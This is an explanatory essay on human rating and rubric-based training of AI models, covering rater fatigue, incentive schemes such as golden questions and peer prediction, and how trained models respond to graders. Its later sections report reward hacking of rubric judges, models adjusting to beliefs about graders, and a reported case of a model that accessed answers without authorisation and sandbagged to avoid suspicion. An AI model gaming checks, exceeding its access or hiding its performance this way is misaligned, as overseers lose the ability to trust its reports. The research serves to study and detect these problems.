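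Breaks and shorter sessions are the obvious response to fatigue, but they don't correct a lasting change in standards. They may also increase the share of ratings that comes from the cautious early phase, if raters need to find their scale again after each break. A few anchor examples after each break would help, but would take some time. None of these studies tested breaks directly, so a developer would have to find the best session length by experiment.

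Statistical correction works best on errors that have a simple pattern. Mathur and colleagues subtracted each worker's average score and divided by the standard deviation, which removes constant strictness and differences in how much of the scale people use, but not drift within a session. A developer can correct for drift if the outputs were shown in random order, by estimating how much scores fall by the fiftieth output and adding that amount back. If the outputs were sorted, the developer can't tell whether late outputs scored worse because of their position or because they were worse.

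Sometimes the developer knows which raters are likely to be more generous but not by how much. The method in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) uses only a ranking of raters by their likely generosity. For example, students with higher grades may rate a course more favourably. The researchers tested the method on real grade distributions from a university course, with simulated ratings and biases. Simple averages and medians did badly when the bias was large, and the new method improved when the grades divided students into finer groups. Because the researchers built the assumed ranking into the simulation, the results don't show how well the method would work if the ranking were wrong.

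### Order effects that a fixed rubric leaves in place

A rubric removes some order effects by leaving raters less discretion. If raters only have to check whether an answer states the interval between doses, having just read a superb answer shouldn't change their verdict. They also can't avoid extreme scores when the only options are yes and no. But on a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly", an answer can still look worse after an excellent one, and a rater who scores clarity from 1 to 10 can still avoid extreme scores early on.

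The gambler's fallacy may be strongest with yes-or-no criteria, because runs of the same answer are easy to notice. Precise wording doesn't guarantee that raters will judge each output independently. Baseball umpires apply a written definition of the strike zone, yet their calls still depended on the previous call. Crowdworkers who judged which of two events came first, a narrow question with a definite answer, showed a larger effect than those who judged whether one sentence followed from another.

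Fatigue is also still a problem under a fixed rubric, because a tired rater can overlook the sentence that meets a criterion. In the Canvas data, work graded later scored lower in engineering and science as well as in the humanities, although the records don't show how many graders used a rubric. A rater's standards can also drift while the rubric stays the same. After 200 answers, a rater may have a different idea of what counts as "clear".

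A developer can reduce some of these distortions by fixing the rating procedure in advance, along with the criteria. The written rule could specify a random order of outputs for each rater, the length of a session, and a practice batch. It should also specify whether raters may change earlier scores. A rater who has seen 50 outputs may be right that their first few scores were too cautious, but letting them revise those scores also lets them adjust the result after seeing how every output did. A practice batch gives raters most of the same experience before any score counts.

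## How pay and checking change what raters report

Even a well-designed rating procedure works only if raters follow it, and the developer can't see how much effort they put in. A label from someone who read two long answers closely looks the same as one from someone who guessed. Economists call this problem moral hazard. One party chooses how hard to work, and another bears much of the harm if the work is poor.

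Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs* why moral hazard is especially hard to control in preference rating. Careful people can prefer different answers, so there is often no true label to check against. The developer also can't trace a disappointing model back to one rater, because the model is trained on many people's labels, often mixed with AI-generated data. The paper cites research that found noise in more than 20% of preferences in many datasets, though tiredness and lack of expertise, as well as low effort, cause errors.

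### When guessing pays

In a toy example, careful reading costs a rater 40 cents more in time and effort per comparison than guessing does. The developer checks 5% of comparisons. A careful rater passes a check 95% of the time and a guesser 50%. If L is what the rater loses by failing a check, guessing pays when

0.40 > 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.50) × L

Guessing leaves the rater better off whenever L, the loss from a failed check, is below about $18. If the developer pays $1 per comparison and only withholds that dollar after a failed check, guessing saves the rater 40 cents and costs about 2 cents on average.

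The developer could make L much larger by threatening to remove anyone who fails a check, but this rule would also remove most careful raters. A batch of 500 comparisons would include about 25 checks, and a careful rater has a 72% chance of failing at least one.

Paying raters to agree with one another creates a different problem, because it can give a rater who has done the work a reason to hide the result. In the case of the missing interval, a rater who knows that the two medicines interact prefers answer A. If that rater expects 70% of the others to choose B, choosing B gives a 70% chance of the bonus and choosing A only 30%.

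### Golden questions

A golden question is an item whose right answer the developer already knows, mixed in with ordinary items. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for these questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The answer must be certain, because a rater can be careful and still "fail" a question on which careful people disagree. The question must also look like the ordinary items. A rater who can recognise 20 golden questions in a batch of 500 could be careful on those alone, putting in $8 worth of effort instead of $200 for the whole batch.

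To find questions for checking raters, Liu, Cai and colleagues run a reward model on the comparisons and keep those where it is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the human labels for over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. They suggest that experts then filter the list. The method takes little work, but it selects easy comparisons, so it tests attention better than judgement. If the experts miss the reward model's mistakes, the check will also fail raters who correctly disagree with the model.

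The researchers tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Some checks were golden questions of this kind, and others were instructions such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared people who passed every check with people who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the remaining questions was larger when the checks were golden questions, so these were better at identifying careless raters. Testing whether golden questions also made anyone more careful would need a comparison with people who expected no checks.

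Suppose a developer puts 20 golden questions in a batch of 500 and pays a bonus to raters who get at least 16 of them right. Raters who are careful throughout almost always pass, and those who guess throughout almost never do. Even so, a bonus that seems to justify being careful throughout can lead raters to guess on some items. If being careful on the whole batch takes $200 of effort and the bonus is $202, a rater who wants the highest average payoff will be careful on about 85% of items and still get the bonus 92% of the time. Doubling the bonus raises the share of careful items only to about 92%.

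Liu, Wang and colleagues measure the gap between what the developer gains in practice and what it would gain if it could observe the rater's effort directly. As the number of checks n grows, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when the rater gets a bonus for reaching a pass mark, and in proportion to 1/n when pay rises with every check passed. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 would cut the gap to about a quarter in the first case and a tenth in the second. More checks make the test more precise, so the rater aims closer to the pass mark.

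No contract makes the gap shrink faster than 1/n, though these rates don't show which contract is better with only a few checks. The results assume that raters dislike risk and that the developer knows enough about their costs to predict how they will respond. For a rater who doesn't mind risk, pay that rises with each check passed is ideal, no matter how few checks there are. In the toy example, that rater would earn about $22 for each golden question answered correctly, with lower basic pay to compensate.

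### Expert review and repeated items

In expert review, an expert judges a random sample of the rater's comparisons, and the developer counts how often the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues suppose that the rater is careful on a share η of items and guesses on the rest. The expected agreement is

(1 + cη) / 2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), p is the probability that a careful rater picks answer A, and pₑ is the probability that the expert does. If both are 73%, then c is 0.21. A careful rater will agree with the expert 61% of the time, and a guesser 50%.

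The difference is so small that the expert has to check many items. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, it took 100 to 500 comparisons to judge one rater reasonably reliably. That range is optimistic, because it assumes a test that could use the exact preferences of the whole population. The fourth dataset had clearer preferences and needed far fewer comparisons. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert may have to check several hundred of them, and the developer might as well hire the expert to do the rating.

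They propose showing raters some items twice and counting how often they make the same choice. A guesser matches their own earlier answer half the time. A careful rater changes their mind with probability δ/2, so the expected agreement is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

This is more informative than expert review when 1 − δ is greater than c. Suppose δ is 0.1, so that careful raters repeat their choice 95% of the time. To tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on a fifth of items, the developer would need about 70 repeated items. On the close comparisons above, it would need about 3,300 expert checks. (Both figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of recognising the careful rater.)

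This advantage depends on why raters disagree. If 73% of people firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B, everyone will repeat their choice and the method works well. If each person is torn and picks A 73% of the time, they will repeat their choice only 61% of the time, and repeated items are no better than expert review. In one set of calculations, Liu, Wang and colleagues set δ at 0.02, meaning careful raters change their minds on 1% of items. They report a similar pattern for other values, but they modelled the comparison rather than observing raters under both systems.

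A rater can also be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the longer answer passes every check that uses repeated items, and so does someone who remembers their earlier choices and repeats them.

### Peer prediction

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can pay raters according to how their answers compare with one another's. This is called peer prediction, and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described an early version in 2005. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a version for cases where neither the truth nor the raters' effort is observable. With two possible answers, it works like this:

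1. Two raters judge one item in common, and each also judges items the other doesn't see.
2. Each earns a point if they agree on the shared item.
3. Each loses a point if their answers to two different items match.

The deduction cancels agreement that would have happened anyway. Two raters who each pick the better answer 80% of the time agree on 68% of items. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, their answers to different items match 50% of the time, so their average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If everyone always picks the first answer, their choices match on different items as often as on the same item, so everyone scores zero. Pay based on agreement alone would reward them more for this than for honest work.

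A rater who guesses also averages zero, so if the developer scores every item, careful work pays when a point is worth more than $2.22. The method requires honest judgements to be positively correlated, so that a rater who finds A better has reason to expect that others will too. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends it to more than two possible answers. Under its mechanism, no equilibrium pays more than the one in which raters report honestly, and honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking. According to *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015), the drawback is that each rater has to do many tasks. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) adds that, for two possible answers and under certain conditions, raters who learn from experience which strategies pay will end up reporting honestly.

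The toy figures allow a rough comparison of the four methods when the developer checks 5% of items:

| Method | Careful rater | Guesser | Difference in pay needed to justify care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden question | Passes 95% | Passes 50% | $18 |
| Repeated item (δ = 0.1) | Matches 95% | Matches 50% | $18 |
| Peer prediction | Averages 0.18 points | Averages 0 points | $44 per point |
| Expert review of a close comparison | Agrees 61% | Agrees 50% | $76 |

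Peer prediction has a serious weakness when used for rating AI outputs. If both raters choose the answer that cites more sources, they agree on every shared item and on half of the others, for an average score of 0.5. Counting sources earns almost three times as much as careful reading and takes less work. Peer prediction's guarantees don't cover this case because they assume that a rater gets either the intended evidence or none.

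The method can also penalise raters for knowing something that others don't. The rater who spots the drug interaction but thinks 70% of others will choose B would expect to score −0.2 on average for choosing A and +0.2 for choosing B. A developer that wants experts to report what other people miss shouldn't make the experts' pay depend on other people's answers.

Most of the guarantees concern average scores, so bonuses and dismissals complicate them. Suppose honest raters mark 90% of answers acceptable, and any two of them agree on 84%. An honest rater averages 0.02 points per item, while one who always marks "acceptable" averages zero. But the honest rater gets a negative score on 13% of items and the other rater on only 9%, so someone who fears dismissal after a negative score would do better to mark every answer acceptable.

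Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore set a stricter standard, under which honesty must give at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. They find that no existing method naturally meets it without strong assumptions. Converting scores into lottery tickets solves the problem but often makes pay less sensitive to the quality of the work. Their own mechanism meets the standard when there are two possible answers.

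A proposal specifically for RLHF is at an earlier stage. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who choose both how hard to work and whether to be truthful. They want a mechanism to have three properties: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. Judging by the names, raters shouldn't be able to settle into answering without looking, a rater should do best by being honest when the others are honest, and the reward for effort should be enough to justify it. They "hope to prove" that their mechanism, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can satisfy all three.

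### Raters who want to change the model

Some raters work hard and still misreport because they care how the model turns out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a basic feature of alignment, in which raters resemble voters. Suppose three people score an output and the developer takes the average. One rater thinks it deserves 7 and expects the other two to give it 5. Reporting 10 instead of 7 would raise the average from 5.7 to 6.7, closer to the score that rater thinks is right. If the developer used the median, the result would be 5 either way.

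*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging raters an amount that depends on everyone's reports, and proves that such a charge can make truthful reporting each rater's best choice, whatever the others do. It suggests that a public agency could impose the charge like a tax, or that a company could use negative payments. Contractors would probably refuse negative payments when other firms offer ordinary wages. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe another approach, Hao and Duan's, in which the developer gradually learns which rater is most accurate. This seems more practical, provided the developer eventually finds out which ratings were right.

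### Why the best inspection rate may not exist

Since checking is expensive, a developer might inspect a few batches at random and promise a large reward for good work. *Clause for Concern*, a 2025 paper by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that this works too well in theory. Its example is a company that buys code from an AI provider and can't see which model the provider used, but the argument also applies to raters.

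Suppose careful work on a batch costs the rater $200 in effort. Inspecting the batch costs $500 and reveals for certain whether the rater was careful. If the developer pays only after a good inspection, the reward has to be $200 divided by the chance of inspection:

| Chance of inspection | Reward | Average total cost if only inspected work earns it | Average total cost if uninspected work earns it too |
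|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | $700 | $700 |
| 63% | $317 | $515 | $632 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $250 | $2,050 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $205 | $20,005 |

In the third column, the developer can always save money by inspecting less often and raising the reward. The cost approaches $200 but never reaches it, because a rater who is certain to escape inspection has no reason to work. No best contract exists, so the game has no Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one party commits to its best plan and the other responds. Contracts that cost close to $200 are also useless in practice, because few people would work for a 1% chance of $20,000.

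Garbuz and colleagues prove that a best contract exists again under either of two restrictions. One is that inspection can never raise a rater's pay. Uninspected raters then get the full reward, as in the last column, so large rewards become expensive. The best inspection rate in the example is about 63%.

The other restriction is that the developer can't commit to an inspection rate. Raters then believe in random inspection only if the developer would lose nothing by carrying it out. Pay without inspection must therefore equal the cost of inspecting plus the expected pay after inspection. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) describes a similar, older result by Jost, in which the principal either inspects or pays the agent what the inspection would have cost. In the toy example, the cheapest contract under this restriction requires the developer to inspect every batch. Garbuz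 and colleagues found other cases in which random inspection still saves money.

Developers can also save money by using a cheap signal to choose what to inspect. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) calculated such a contract for buying answers from one of three OpenAI models. The buyer sent only short answers for human comparison and, assuming each good answer was worth $2, ended up 14% better off than under the best contract that didn't select answers this way. In a second case, about fixing software bugs, the best contract called for inspecting work that had passed every initial test if inspection was cheap, but work that had failed every test if inspection cost more. This suggests that the most suspicious ratings may not always be the best ones to check.

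### What contractors describe

Industry reports suggest that many raters have both the means and a reason to cut corners. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that contractors had lost work on OpenAI projects for using AI to do it. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, 404 Media reviewed internal documents and interviewed three anonymous contractors. Two said that people had been removed for this reason. One claimed that colleagues use AI "all the time". Mercor, which supplied two of the three, said on the record that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

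Several of the usual checks rely on lazy raters guessing, so a rater who uses AI instead can defeat them. A language model will probably get golden questions right, especially if the developer picked ones that were easy for a reward model. It can also be consistent without being accurate, as GPT-4.1 mini was in Im's study. Raters who use the same model will also agree with one another.

The documents told reviewers to look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive phrasing, frequent em dashes and unusually fast work, but to judge the overall pattern and not use detection software. They also told reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the rater, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. That is a sound reason, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If 5% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers flag 80% of those who do and 5% of those who don't, they would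 flag 400 people correctly and 475 wrongly.

A fourth anonymous contractor, who had worked for several firms, admitted to sometimes choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. The contractor doubted that this mattered because hundreds of others were rating the same kind of material. Golden questions would catch someone who did this often. One person's account isn't enough to tell how common the behavior is.

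Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports the account of a contractor, under the pseudonym Victoria, who worked for a leading AI laboratory through a broker. She says the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she got no pay for tasks that ran over. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions. The number of workers tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. These details rest on her account alone. Bianet also reports that Scale AI, which runs the rating platform Outlier, agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and intrusive monitoring.

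If Victoria's account is accurate, these conditions weakened the incentive to be careful. When a task takes ten minutes to do well and the limit is eight, careful work earns nothing, however likely a check is. Raters who expect little further work also have less to lose from dismissal. A developer could improve quality more by extending the time limit than by adding checks.

### Which terms to announce and which to keep secret

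Raters respond only to consequences they know about, so a developer should fix and announce pay rates, time limits, the pass mark and what happens to raters who miss it. It should also specify any AI tools it bans, since the rules in the 404 Media documents prohibited reviewers from using even Grammarly and AI translation. Changing these terms during a project makes raters less likely to believe the next promise. The scoring rule should also stay fixed within a batch, or raters can fail a check for following an earlier version.

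The developer should keep secret which items are golden questions or repeats, because a rater who knew could guess on the rest. It should also keep secret the signs that reviewers use to detect AI. This secrecy works better than the strategic opacity that Ederer and colleagues studied in incentive schemes, because it doesn't require raters to dislike risk. Raters have to be careful on every item because they can't tell which ones are checks.

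It is less clear whether a developer should tell raters what share of items it will check. A vague warning may deter people who overestimate the risk of being checked, but experienced raters will learn roughly how often checks happen. A developer that announces a rate will be tempted to skip the checks once the work is done, since checking can no longer improve the work. Golden questions largely remove this temptation because they are already in the batch when the rater starts, and software can mark them automatically.

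A developer can keep its terms secret and still fix them in advance. It should record the answers to its golden questions before any ratings arrive, so that it can't save on bonuses by deciding later that a reasonable answer was wrong. Once it has stopped using those questions, it could show raters the ones they failed and let them dispute the answers. If it suspects a rater of using AI, it could have a second reviewer judge the work independently, and let the rater explain how they reached their ratings before it dismisses them. It could do both without revealing which signs of AI use its reviewers look for.

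## What trained models do with the rule that grades them

A language model in training usually does not see its rubric or scores. The training algorithm changes the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The model may come to follow a rule because past rewards have given it a habit, which persists whether or not anyone is grading, or because it has formed beliefs about what its graders want and acts on them. Only the second resembles a contractor working from written terms of pay. If the rule changes, a habit lasts until further training removes it, while a model that acts on beliefs can behave differently as soon as it thinks another rule applies.

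### Habits that outlast the rule

Developers often train models on maths problems using a program that checks the final answer. The program has to find the answer first, so it usually credits only answers in a particular format. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) tested how this training affects models that are later asked for a different format.

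Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on school-level word problems. One version of the training gave the model credit for putting its answer in a box, and the other for putting it after four hash signs. Before training, the model used the hash signs in 95% of its responses when asked to. After training on boxes, this share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Almost all the responses without the requested hash signs used a box instead.

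Habit is a simpler explanation for the model's preference for boxes than a belief that a grader still wanted them. Chang and colleagues produced a similar preference without any grader or reward, by having a model imitate 7,377 worked answers. Changing only the marker before the final answer, from a box to hash signs, reversed which format the model handled better. Such habits aren't inevitable, since another model kept to the requested format almost perfectly when the choice was between two data formats it already handled well.

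### Beliefs about the grader

A model that optimizes for a high score and one that follows its developer's intent will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader without changing its rewards.

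Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each to continue thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models behaved, so neither copy could simply imitate behaviour from them.

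The documents need to describe graders and users who want different things. In early tests, documents about the grader alone also changed models' estimates of what other people wanted, so a model might adopt the grader's style to suit users.

Højmark and colleagues measured how often each copy used a given style, f, and calculated

Δ = logit R(grader likes f, users dislike it) − logit R(grader dislikes f, users like it)

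where R is the share of programs that use f and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure sensitive when a style is already very common or very rare. As a check, the researchers trained models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

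They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

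The late version's rate was close to 87% before it read any documents, so the larger change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. That belief made the model keep its promise even though its documents also implied that OpenAI's leadership preferred finished tasks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model also shifted towards the grader during training, though the strength of the shift varied between tests.

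This is good evidence that some models act on beliefs about graders. It covers only coding tasks, and the researchers can't rule out that some feature of the documents made the grader more persuasive. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that the released model received.

Models sometimes reason openly about graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI reported that o3 did so increasingly often during capabilities training. The share of its responses to alignment tests that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tasks. It also searched its files for a grader more often. However, its beliefs could be wrong. For example, it might recognise an alignment test but conclude that the test rewarded obeying a dangerous instruction rather than refusing it.

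A model's explicit reasoning about graders is weaker evidence than the document experiment, because that reasoning may not affect what the model does. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 mentioned oversight increasingly often, but its rate of misbehaviour ended about where it began. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that any capable model will consider where its input came from, which makes it hard to say what counts as reasoning "outside" a scenario. A reply there cites the document experiment as more rigorous evidence that models adapt to what they think a grader wants.

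A model can also track its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

### Training on fixed rubrics

Training with a fixed rubric can improve a model just by changing its habits. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Before training, stronger language models wrote a rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

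The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Training with a method called GRPO then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues compared three ways of using criteria. The first applied one generic list to every question. The second checked each criterion in a question's own rubric and added up fixed weights. The third showed the judge the rubric but gave it limited discretion to choose an overall score from 1 to 10. They also trained models with a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

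Letting the judge choose the score with the rubric in view worked best overall. It beat the judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. The generic list did worse than the specific rubrics. The researchers attribute this to the list missing what each question required.

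A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 for testing:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

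A reference answer alone produces much of the gain, so some of the benefit comes from telling the judge, in any form, what a good answer contains. The weights seem to matter less. In another comparison, removing the importance labels didn't lower the score, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it from 37.2% to 34.9%.

These results are stronger evidence for specific criteria than for fixed totals. They also don't compare rubrics with people judging freely, since every judge was a language model. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training scores and graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would also have scored well on HealthBench. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain by such exploitation because its questions have known answers.

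*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to following instructions. It argues for objective requirements that each cover one aspect of quality, partly because wrongly giving credit often harms training more than wrongly withholding it. Checklists that a language model wrote after seeing candidate responses were more objective and better overall, though less natural. This matches the experience of people who discovered their criteria while grading. In early experiments, however, models trained to complete checklists sometimes produced an overview of the response instead of the response itself.

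### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

A rubric can fail in training because the judge gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because an answer can meet every criterion and still be poor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with one of two judges grading its answers. The weaker judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the stronger was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its scores did not affect training. At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit from the training judge. They then calculated what share of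 that credit, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Rejected credit, medical | Rejected credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria before training began. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its reliability during training, because training keeps producing more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

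Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of these mistakes, they gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that stated the dose when the criterion required the dose and the interval. In another third, they gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, they accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. A developer can reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting compound criteria, as the checklist paper recommends.

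The weaker judge's scores gave no warning. They kept rising to the end of training, while the medical model's performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues found another signal that doesn't require a panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and then calculated how probable the model would have found those answers without the rubric. Averaged over answers, the measure is

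Δ = log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it

Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric as it would with the rubric in its prompt. Within each run, Δ correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of when they did. A developer could stop training when Δ stops rising.

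In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases to study how reward hacking begins. Because they know the biases, they can identify when a model starts to exploit them, which is much harder with an ordinary judge whose biases overlap.

Better rubrics might also make judges harder to fool. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) developed a rubric from AI agents' attempts at customer-service tasks and a record of which attempts had succeeded. They then froze the rubric and applied it to new attempts. The judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% under a generic rubric. This is a reduction of about a third, not roughly half as Quinn and colleagues describe it, and the whole difference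 comes from three attempts. Developing a rubric on a trial batch and then freezing it is sensible, but three attempts are too few to show that it works.

### When the rubric is the problem

A more accurate judge doesn't help with qualities that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the original medical model with the version trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

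When graded on seven-point scales without the rubrics, the trained model's answers were more complete (up 1.07 points) but less accurate (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and much less concise (down 2.91). The rubrics help explain this, since about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. A rubric's author can more easily list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory predicts this pattern when a principal rewards only what it can measure.

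Training with the stronger judge instead of the weaker one still roughly halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions. The panel's judgement without a rubric is also an imperfect measure of quality, since its members may dislike long answers more than patients do, although taste is less likely to explain the drop in accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each version only once, and they note that their analysis doesn't prove that the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion caused the decline.

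The two Scale AI studies, by Gunjal and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues, are less contradictory than they seem. In the first, models trained with criteria turned out better than models trained on an AI judge's unaided score. The second shows that a model can improve by its rubric's standard while getting worse by another. Neither shows whether a model trained on rubrics would beat one trained on careful human preferences.

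### Higher scores without more correct answers

The gap between a score and what it is meant to measure is easiest to see when answers are simply right or wrong. Chang and colleagues had people who didn't know which model had written each response judge a sample of 625. The judges first recorded which answer the response committed to, then checked whether it was correct. All gains are in percentage points:

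| Model and test | Gain under the strict scoring program | Gain in correct answers, as judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, word problems | 64.3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, word problems | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harder maths | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 |

The ranges in the last column come from responses whose final answer was unclear. Sampling error is much larger than these ranges, so correct answers could have increased or decreased in every row. But in all three cases, the score rose more than correct answers did, by a margin too large for sampling error to explain.

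Most of the extra score came from format. The strict program counted an answer only if it followed the hash signs, while the lenient one took the last number in the response if no answer followed them. The strict gain is the lenient gain plus the reduction in the gap between the two scores, which for Qwen2.5-1.5B is 4.6 + 59.7 = 64.3 points. Before training, the model had often solved the problem but put the answer in the wrong place. When the researchers rewarded correct answers in any format, the strict gain fell from 63 points to 7.

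Sometimes the required format introduced a mistake. In 67 of 500 responses to the harder problems, one trained model gave the right answer in a box but a wrong one after the hash signs. In one case, it worked out −50 but reported 50.

A model that learns to answer in a fixed format is more useful to a developer whose program reads the answers. But some of the gain comes from learning the format rather than from better mathematics.

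### What a model can learn from free judgement

Letting people decide the score removes these particular loopholes, but a model can still learn to produce whatever people approve of. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which flattered users, showed this in matters of taste. The same process can also teach a model to make wrong answers convincing.

In a toy example, a model answers half of its questions correctly. Raters approve 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. They approve 60% of wrong answers if the model adds a confident explanation and plausible references. Suppose training makes the model dress up all its wrong answers in this way:

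| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Answers that raters approve | 60% | 75% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The ratings improve by 15 points although the answers are no better, so the raters' approval has become less informative. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training would reinforce the convincing explanations even if the model had no beliefs about raters. A developer could detect this by having specialists check random samples of approved answers from before and after training.

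A fixed rule could reduce the incentive by giving credit for admitting uncertainty. If "I don't know" always earns 0.7, a model with probability p of being right does better by answering when

0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) > 0.7

or when p is above one third. To make the model answer only when it is at least 80% sure, the developer would have to set the credit at 0.84. Raters judging freely might never give that much, because an admission of ignorance looks less helpful than a good explanation. But the rule's author has to know how often raters fall for wrong answers, and that rate will rise if the model becomes more convincing.

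A model with beliefs about its overseers could go further and try to influence what they think of it. Højmark and colleagues report a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Revising the rubric between rounds

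A developer can repair a rubric whenever a model finds a gap in it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite two systems that change their criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* compares pairs of responses to find new criteria, and *DR Tulu* trains models for in-depth research. The argument for such systems is that rubrics written beforehand can miss behaviour that emerges only as the model changes.

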